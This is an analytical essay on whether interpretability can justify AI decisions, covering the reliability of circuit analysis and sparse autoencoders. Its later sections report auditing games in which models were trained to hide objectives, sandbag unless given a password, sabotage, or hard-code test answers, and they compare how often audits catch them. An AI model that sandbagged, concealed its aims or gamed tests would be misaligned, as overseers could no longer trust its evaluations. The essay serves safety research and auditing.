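The second item is easy to overlook and can matter a great deal. Suppose one terrorist and 50,000 fans come to a match. A system that lets everyone in makes only one mistake, so it is about 99.998% accurate. It would be an excellent system if admitting a terrorist were no worse than turning away a fan. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object to treating the two mistakes as equally bad, and they see it as a merit of their approach that people would know what to object to.

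The same problem arose in practice with a widely used American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted costs accurately, but in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A perfect account of how it calculated costs would not have revealed this underestimate, because the developers' mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need.

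Loi and colleagues also argue that if a model pursues justified goals to a justified degree and an organisation applies it consistently, each decision has a procedural justification, even when it rests on a wrong prediction. They borrow from John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions. In their example, a hospital allocates life-saving treatment by lottery. The other patients have a legitimate complaint if the doctor in charge skips the lottery to treat the head physician's son, but not if the son wins the lottery.

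This is convincing for lotteries, where there is no correct answer. It is less convincing when someone can show that the decision was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating, who should be able to overturn the decision as a matter of moral principle. A university might do nothing wrong by acting on a well-tested detector, but it would be wrong to keep the penalty after the student had proved their innocence.

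Even a well-designed system therefore still needs a way for people to challenge individual decisions. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explanations differ in kind from justifications, and that an algorithmic system must be justifiable and contestable to be legitimate. Henin also worked on the French system for allocating donor hearts, where patients have good reason to want both a justification and a way to contest decisions. On this view, a patient must be able to argue with a justification, so a sound argument that the hospital keeps private is not enough.

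Explanations of the model help only somewhat with such challenges. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that wrong decisions sometimes come from outside the model's internal logic. If a nurse typed in the wrong blood test result, for example, the patient needs to see the record. Learning that the model was very unsure about their case can also help the patient, though that is not much of an explanation.

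### From mechanism to permission

People who think that interpretability can justify using a model are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The model works by mechanism M.
2. M gives the model property P.
3. P meets standard S.
4. S is the right standard for this use.

If all four are true, using the model is permissible. Suppose researchers have completely traced a model that allocates kidneys. The mechanism they find is that the model estimates how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant and ranks patients by that number alone. The resulting property is that patients with higher estimates always come first, however long anyone else has waited. The hospital's standard is that kidneys should go to the patients who will gain the most years of life.

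Interpretability can support the first premise directly by showing which parts of the network calculate the estimate and what happens when researchers change them. It can also support the second premise, because the property follows from the mechanism. But tests can support the second premise even when nobody knows the mechanism, so Babic and colleagues can say that explanation is unnecessary.

The third premise requires facts from outside the network. The model meets the hospital's standard only if its estimates are accurate, and the hospital has to check them against what happened to patients. Some standards concern only the model itself, such as a rule that waiting time must not affect the ranking. There may then be nothing further to measure, but people still have to interpret the rule. For instance, they must use the rule's purpose to decide whether a model that counts years on dialysis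 is counting waiting time.

The fourth premise is a moral claim. Under the hospital's standard, a 30-year-old who joined the queue yesterday would usually come before a 60-year-old who has waited six years. Some people think this is right because it saves more years of life, and others think six years of waiting should also count. They could agree about what every neuron in the model does and still disagree about this.

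A finding about a model's mechanism can lead people to change their standard. The hypothetical lender that discovered a list of postcodes in its model might wonder whether it should judge anyone by their address. But the reason for a new standard would be that judging people by their address is unfair, which would be true even if the lender had never used a model.

It is easier to use interpretability against a model than in its favour, because showing that the model's use is permissible requires all four premises, whereas finding that it breaks one rule it must obey can be enough to show that its use is impermissible. If the rule forbids using a patient's race, for example, finding a mechanism that uses race is enough to show that the model should not be used.

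### When a cause defeats a justification

Babic and colleagues' own examples depend on causes more than their conclusion suggests. They imagine 100 patients queuing for kidneys, with 50 white patients in the first 50 places and Black patients in the rest. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. The white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, while the Black patients are in their twenties and otherwise well. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how Tom's place could be justifiable, but note that if the hospital had assigned the places at random, one could argue that the result was fair despite its racial pattern. They think a lottery would usually be a bad way to allocate organs, but might be justifiable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

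The patients are in the same order in both versions, and only the cause of that order differs, so anyone who wants to use the defence needs to know the cause. With 100 patients, they could infer it from the order, since a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. But with only three white and three Black patients, a fair lottery would put all the white patients first once in 20 attempts, so nobody could tell from that one queue whether the hospital had held a lottery or discriminated.

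The comparison with appeal courts has a similar exception. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it would matter if a trial judge had taken a bribe, but call such cases extreme. The bribed judge's written opinion might still be impeccable, and every reason in it would count in favour of the decision. If the bribe matters anyway, a cause can defeat a justification without weakening any of the normative reasons behind it. Bribery may be rare among judges, but models often learn to use forbidden factors without anyone intending it, because training reinforces the use of whatever predicts the data.

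Babic and colleagues also describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. They think the policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but may not be if doctors more often fail to recognise how ill the Black patients are. The hospital therefore has to find out what caused the difference, but the answer may have nothing to do with the inside of a model. Staff could re-examine a sample of the patients they refused and see how many were sicker than the records suggested.

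### Duties about how to decide

A decision can wrong a person even when its outcome is acceptable. Suppose Babic's court clerk was right, and the judge denied parole because of the orange shirt. The prisoner might also be dangerous, which would be a good normative reason to keep them in prison. They would still have a complaint, because nobody had considered their case. The right remedy would be a new hearing, which might well end in the same decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl have this kind of complaint in mind when they say that decision-makers have duties of consideration.

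Loi and colleagues' requirement of consistency is another duty of this kind, and Babic and colleagues accept something similar. Suppose the hospital responds to the racial imbalance by switching, halfway through the outbreak, from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest. The final group of treated patients might be racially balanced, but Babic and colleagues think the process could still be objectionable, and that the hospital should at least disclose the switch and give its reasons. Checking whether a hospital has kept to its stated rule requires knowing which rule actually governed its decisions.

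A defender of Babic and colleagues could say that these duties belong to people. If a doctor uses a model's ranking only as a suggestion, checks it against the medical record and decides for good reasons, it may not matter how the model arrived at the ranking. This is a good reply when the doctor has time to consider each case and often disagrees with the model, but not when the doctor approves hundreds of rankings a day, because then the model effectively makes the decision and the doctor's reasons come afterwards.

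### How much causal knowledge is enough

Babic and colleagues need causal knowledge whenever a standard forbids a factor or governs how people decide, but they can often get it without mechanistic knowledge, by studying the model from outside. A hospital could take 10,000 patient records, change only the recorded race, and run the model again. If patients move up or down the queue, the hospital knows that race affects the ranking without having examined any neurons. The hospital could also check whether its stated reason fits its decisions. If it claims to treat the sickest patients first but has often refused patients sicker than those it treated, it needs a different justification.

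Tests like these can miss a factor that enters indirectly. A model may infer a patient's race from their postcode and so still discriminate after the hospital changes or deletes the recorded race. Internal evidence could be very useful here, because researchers might find a pattern of activity that tracks race, remove it, and see whether the ranking changes. But the pattern might also carry medical information, so a change in the ranking would justify investigating further but would not by itself prove discrimination.

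Even a confirmed finding of this kind needs a moral argument to go with it. Loi and colleagues point out that developers sometimes give a model information about race to make its errors more equal between groups. An explanation showing that a loan decision would have changed if the applicant had been of another race might then look damning, even though the purpose was fairness. Whether that purpose excuses using race depends on which standard is right. Someone who believes race must never enter into the decision will reject the excuse, while someone who cares most about equal error rates may accept it.

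A hospital can sometimes avoid this difficulty by choosing a simpler model. Babic and colleagues still favour models that people can understand directly, such as short decision trees, for critical decisions where these work well enough. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that such models are sometimes less accurate, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly than to accept an explanation that merely sounds right. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting when allocating kidneys, where the forbidden factors matter a great deal and the relevant medical facts fit on a form, but a simple model may not work at all for reading scans.

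## Whether a mechanistic account is true of the model

A mechanistic account can justify trusting or distrusting a model only if the account is true of that model. A hospital that learns its model infers patients' race has a strong reason to stop using it if the finding is correct. A developer who cites a harmful-plan feature in a safety case likewise needs the account of that feature to be correct. But researchers have repeatedly obtained convincing accounts of networks that had learned nothing.

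### Faithfulness and completeness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. To check the steps, researchers would choose a set of inputs and compare the internal states that the explanation predicts at each layer with the model's actual activations. For example, someone might explain a model's multiplication as repeated addition when the model has actually memorised a times table. The explanation gives the right answers for small numbers, but it wrongly implies that the model could handle numbers outside the table.

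An explanation can be accurate for English prompts and wrong for French ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as relative to the data and to the way researchers measure error. A claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies both.

Completeness is about how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. An account of the invented loan model that mentioned income, debt and missed payments but left out postcodes would be faithful in what it described, but incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a common measure for tools that reconstruct a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoders. It uses the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts text badly:

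share recovered = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer removed − normal loss)

If the loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when researchers remove the layer's activity, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the share recovered is (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2) = 95%. A model with that score can still be much weaker than the original, because the score measures improvement over a model without the layer, which is almost useless. Bushnaq's comparison with models trained on far less computing power shows how much the remaining gap can matter.

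An average can also hide the behaviour a developer is worried about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a circuit may explain average behaviour but miss a pathway that only unusual prompts activate. For example, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on all but one prompt in 10,000, where another mechanism takes over, still matches the model 99.99% of the time. The paper recommends adding stress tests with prompts designed to activate other mechanisms, which helps as long as someone can guess what those prompts might be.

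### What an intervention shows

Researchers have often studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is "Anna", and researchers call the task indirect object identification. Suppose they think a certain part of the model records which name appeared twice. They run the model on a second sentence, in which Anna gives the drink, and copy that part's activity into the first run. If the answer changes from "Anna" to "Tom", the part influences the answer.

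Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what different kinds of evidence can support, using three levels that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association.** Activity at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it.
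- **Intervention.** Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, on average, over the prompts that researchers tried. This shows influence, but the same change may do nothing against a new jailbreak.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change would have made the model refuse. This is a claim about a single case, and an average over many prompts does not establish it.

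Researchers can check a counterfactual claim by rerunning the prompt with one thing changed. But they have to decide what else to hold fixed, because changing one component alters what every later component receives.

Copying activity from one run to another, known as patching, can show that a part is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary or the only part that could do so. Networks often contain backups that may compensate when researchers remove a component, which some call the hydra effect. A component can therefore matter even if removing it changes nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) recounts that a prominent 2023 paper used patching to identify the GPT-2 circuit for the names task. A year later, other researchers showed that some forms of patching can produce an illusion, in which researchers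 change a pattern that the behaviour does not normally depend on, perhaps activating a dormant pathway.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. The phrase "the circuit for refusal", for example, suggests that there is only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* asks researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. That seems a modest requirement for a claim that might be used in a safety case.

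### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own standards. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

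The network was so small that the researchers could try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

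The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging because language models do many tasks. But the last few layers of a bigger network, trained on handwritten zeros and ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

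These counts overstate the practical disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but that difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

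*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides some evidence from GPT-2, a real but small language model. Mahale imagined two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool but choose different reasonable settings, and ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2's names task, taking every option from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of where the behaviour arises and how many components are involved. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements located the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones, so the analysts could easily contradict each other.

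Mahale also checked whether the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism. They apparently were not, since the median pair shared only 4% of their connections and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, they disagreed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore did better than chance, but this is still too much disagreement for a reliable measurement.

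### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Someone who tests 200 meaningless patterns at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten of them to pass.

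*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration in which researchers replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers. They gave the randomized model 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network's activations contain information about the input words, and a probe can learn that a word like "dreadful" indicates a negative review. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

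Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with a popular automatic test, in which a language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to tell text with the right words marked from text with the wrong words marked. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input words with noise, so features can fail the test, but passing it doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

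However, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth of the network, while those from trained models depended less on single words in the later layers. A description such as "the word 'bridge'" can get an excellent score without showing anything about what training added. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the usual scores but add random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is.

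Causal abstraction, a stricter method, was supposed to avoid these problems by relying on interventions. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and look for a map between its steps and the model's activations. In the names task, the algorithm might have one intermediate step that records whether the person giving the drink was named first or second. Researchers change the value of this step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these tests in which the two agree.

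*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, if the map between the two may be as complicated as they like. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and could lead to any of the possible outputs. The match can be trivial because a complicated enough map does the computation itself, much as a codebook can turn any string of digits into a sonnet if the codebook already contains the sonnet.

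In experiments that went beyond their proof, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to get 100% agreement between the algorithm and language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps, which can only combine activations in simple ways, came close to full agreement only in the fully trained model. This supports using linear maps, as most researchers do. But restricting the maps in this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in this case but admit that they cannot formally justify it.

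The proof also has a limit, because it guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that the map will work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, it did badly.

### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known set of features from a commercial model by training sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them activated at least once in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words).

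Templeton and colleagues tested their interpretations by asking another model to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, and by turning features up to see whether the behaviour changed accordingly. When they set a feature for unsafe code to five times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a program with a classic security flaw. Other results are also hard to dismiss as artefacts of the method. The features often responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had trained only on text. Features from a random network would be unlikely to do this, because they are tied to particular words.

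Turning a feature up to five times its maximum puts the model in a state it never normally enters. The result is good evidence of what the feature can cause, but weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use. When Templeton and colleagues turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and self-hatred, but they note that this does not mean it would say racist things when operating normally.

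They also acknowledged larger gaps. Their set of features was incomplete, and they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computation. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in one layer's activations, which left up to 35% unexplained, and the study did not cover the other layers. They cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

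Progress since then has been uneven. The most encouraging result on completeness is Cammarata's preliminary audit of the neurons in one language model, though it does not cover how the neurons work together.

Researchers have become better at finding flaws in their own tests of faithfulness. The usual test of a circuit replaces all the signals from outside it, for instance with signals from another prompt, and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that the circuit then has to work with inputs it would never normally receive. It might score well because it copes with them, not because the model relies on it.

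To see how much this matters, they checked which circuit in pairs of equal size better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the usual score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs. In a separate test with circuits they had altered by hand, replacing the missing signals with zeros led the score to rank the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs on one task. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the score was wrong, it ranked the circuits correctly in 96. Their own check also replaces outside signals, so it is imperfect too. But the usual score's frequent failure on even this test is troubling, because automatic methods use such scores to decide which circuit to report.

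### How researchers can do better

Most of these failures have partial remedies, and some take little compute. Researchers can run the same analysis on randomised versions of the model and compare the results with those from the real one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this often requires no retraining, and 20 randomised versions are enough for a basic test. If the finding were an artefact, the real model would score higher than all 20 only about once in 21 attempts (4.8%). This test only rules out the crudest mistakes. A finding that passes it depends on something the model learned, but the explanation of the finding may still be wrong.

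Predicting new cases is a more demanding test. Sutter's flexible map looked perfect until it was tested on new names. An explanation deserves much more confidence if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions that weren't used to construct it, and even more if the new cases differ from the old ones in ways that matter for the intended use.

Agreement between methods helps if the methods would fail for different reasons, but two methods that both assume linear maps can make the same mistake. Mahale usefully suggests relying on a finding only if a large majority of reasonable analyses produce it. In the GPT-2 study, 41% of the analyses produced the most common statement, far short of even the loosest threshold of 80%.

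Another reply is that several explanations can be true at once. Physicists can derive the same motion from Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, and few of them see this as a problem. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation used only for prediction and control may not need to be unique. A network may also contain two routes to the same answer, each sufficient by itself. An explanation of either route would then be true, as long as it didn't claim to describe the only mechanism.

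This reply works for only some of the cases. If one analyst says that a behaviour arises mainly in the early layers and another says the late ones, they are answering the same question, and at least one of them is wrong unless both routes exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a model has a unique ideal explanation, which researchers can approach more or less closely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the more pluralist view that no single explanation is correct for every purpose, but that how well an explanation does is objective once researchers fix the question, the form of the answer and the measure of error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. This is good advice even for someone who believes in one true explanation, because they still need evidence that singles it out.

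### What a partly faithful account can support

Whether a gap or an ambiguity matters depends on the claim someone wants to make. Suppose two analysts disagree about which circuit in the kidney model uses race. Both find that removing a pattern associated with race changes the ranking, even after they account for the medical information the pattern carries. The hospital then has good reason to suspend the model, whichever analyst is right. But to repair the model by deleting a circuit, the hospital needs to know which one to delete and whether another would take over its role.

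Some claims therefore survive a very incomplete account, while others need almost everything:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This pattern influences the output on prompts like these | An intervention, compared with a suitable baseline |
| It will have the same influence in a new setting | Correct predictions in settings that differ in the same way |
| Removing this part will stop the behaviour | Evidence that no backup will take over |
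| The behaviour never occurs unless this pattern is active | An account of every route to the behaviour |

Researchers can already meet the first requirement for many patterns in large models. Meeting it is often all they need to do, as it was for questioning Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect alignment score.

A purely practical attitude to interpretability can go wrong on the second requirement. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practice task is informative only if researchers rule out other internal explanations that would pass that task but fail at the real one. Researchers need to think of these alternatives and test them, but they do not need a full account of the model.

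Grosse's safety case depends on the last claim. A partly faithful account gives that claim very little support, because the account can be right about every pattern it describes and still omit the route a dangerous model would use.

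## Whether inspection can show that a danger is absent

A release decision often depends on a negative claim, for example that the model has no hidden aim that would lead it to do harm. Nobody can yet give the complete account of a large model that would prove such a claim. Developers can still inspect the model, find nothing, and conclude that the aim is less likely than they had thought. How much less likely depends on how often the inspection would have found the aim if it were there.

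### Nanda's argument

Many people in AI safety have believed that interpretability is the most reliable way to find out whether a danger is absent, because a deceptive AI could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processing. Neel Nanda used to be one of them. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, Nanda argued that they are right about the weaknesses of testing but hold interpretability to a lower standard than testing.

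Besides the gaps and errors in current tools, Nanda points to a long tail of odd rules of thumb and special cases that networks seem to contain alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that an important ability like deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms, but can't be sure. This makes it very hard to prove that deception is absent. If researchers understand 99% of a model and have found no deception, it could be in the remaining 1%, and nobody knows whether understanding even 99.99% would be enough. A clever enough model might also come to organise its processing in ways that researchers can't interpret with the available tools.

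One reply is that developers could run only the part they understand. If they have explained 99.9% of a model, they could build a copy that leaves out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Nanda accepts that this might work under a much stricter definition of understanding, but thinks current methods would carry unexplained behaviour into the copy. For example, the exact strength of a feature may hold information that is missing from its description.

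Nanda concludes that neither testing nor interpretability is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards (perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) against AI far more intelligent than people. Nanda is not very confident about this, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might discover much better methods.

Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards. Probes take so little compute that a developer can run them on every conversation and use a slower check, such as having another model read the chain of thought, when a probe flags one. A tool that misses many cases is still useful if it catches some that the other safeguards miss. Nanda is also more optimistic about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't.

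This is a persuasive argument against expecting near-certainty. But an inspection that found most hidden aims would still be very useful. Researchers can try to measure how many an inspection finds by planting flaws in models and asking other people to look for them.

### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known of these auditing games, held in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

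The teams could combine several techniques, so the result does not show how well the tools that inspect the model's internals would have done alone. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one technique was to train sparse autoencoders and inspect the active features, which helped reveal the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs only the model's outputs. They had the model write the user's next message, in which it might reveal things it had learned to hide in its own replies. The model's training data also seems to have been important, since *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that auditors with earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, had not found the objective without access to that data.

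Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model using the tool that turns activations into sentences. These agents were better at finding the root of the problem than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. This is an advance because an outside auditor may not have that data. The result clearly favors the internal tool, but it comes from one model with one planted objective.

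### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Every model was also trained not to confess, by one of two methods. An AI agent then questioned each model, usually with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

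The agent's guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only have ordinary conversations with the model. The best tool, which used only the model's outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write many varied fragments of text for the model to continue. The next two best tools also used only outputs. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made almost no difference on another group. On models with the more effective training against confession, agents with internal tools did slightly worse than agents that only talked to the model.

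For example, some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two output-only tools.

Sometimes an internal tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A detection rate therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent in these investigations, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same features.

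Output-only tools have an obvious advantage when a model's outputs reveal how it makes decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to control for this. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

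When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for their reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the best internal tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the decision, raised the investigator's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Internal tools therefore did better than asking in the situation that matters most for finding deception, but only slightly, and the rules tested were far simpler than any an auditor would face in practice.

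### The UK AI Security Institute's game

Neither AuditBench nor *Pando* measures how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model, because every model in them had something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included models that were not sandbagging in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can, for instance so that evaluators overlook a dangerous ability.

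A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password allowed the red team to prove that these two models could do better. The other three were harmless, although two of those had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

The team classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the team may have exaggerated its confidence, but it was plainly mistaken. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the team's trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The team still gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging,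 partly because they expected a model of that size to do better.

Cedar's written answers looked innocent because its mistakes resembled those of a weaker model. Internal probes, which the blue team had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, could have helped. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but they also responded to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes did not work on Oak, the other sandbagger.

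In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test and looked for a sudden improvement. This exposed Cedar and helped to clear one of the harmless models. However, the team became less suspicious of Oak and so finished with only two correct classifications. It had run out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

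Tools that examine a model's internals worked better than output-only methods in this game, and training the models worked better than both. Training requires access to a model's weights, but no understanding of how it works. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they do not estimate how often any method would succeed.

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is reassuring about overt sabotage, but a safety case usually has to cover concealed sabotage too.

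### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. An inspection detects 80% of such aims and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have a harmful aim, and the inspection would miss 10 of them. It would also pass 855 of the 950 sound models. If the developer's model passes, the chance that it has a harmful aim is therefore 10/865, or about 1.2%.

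In general, if p is the chance before the inspection, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

chance after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same calculation shows what happens when the inspection is worse than the developer thinks, or when the developer adds another:

| Inspection, with 10% false alarms | Flawed models that pass, out of 50 | Sound models that pass, out of 950 | Chance of the flaw after a clean result |
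|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 80% detection | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| One, with 30% detection | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| Two independent ones, each with 80% detection | 2 | about 770 | 0.3% |
| Two with 80% detection and the same blind spots | 10 | 770 to 855 | 1.2–1.3% |

The second row is the most worrying. If a tool detects 80% of planted flaws but only 30% of those that arise naturally, a clean result does little to lower the probability of a natural flaw, and a developer who relies on the 80% figure will estimate the remaining risk at less than a third of its true level.

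Small tests leave a lot of room for this kind of error, even if the planted flaws are realistic. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model found seven of ten planted behaviours. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With the same 5% starting chance of a flaw and 10% false alarm rate, a clean result would leave a 3.7% chance of a flaw at the lowest detection rate and a 0.4% chance at the highest.

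A single inspection would need a detection rate of about 98.3% to reduce the chance to 0.1%. For the developer to be 95% confident of that rate, the inspection would have to find about 175 planted flaws in a row, far more than in any published auditing game.

An alarm is easier to use. In the first example, 40 of the 135 models that set off an alarm would have the aim, so an alarm raises the chance from 5% to about 30%. That is far from proof, but it gives investigators something specific to look for. This is a good reason for Nanda to be more optimistic about demonstrating misalignment.

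A second inspection helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. The blue team in the sandbagging game read Cedar's transcripts and also tried many different prompts. Both checks relied on Cedar's outputs, and Cedar passed both. The probes and the training method used other evidence, and each pointed to Cedar. Internal tools can share blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how language models trained to read another model's activations can become blind to particular concepts. Two such readers with similar training might well miss the same thing.

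### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

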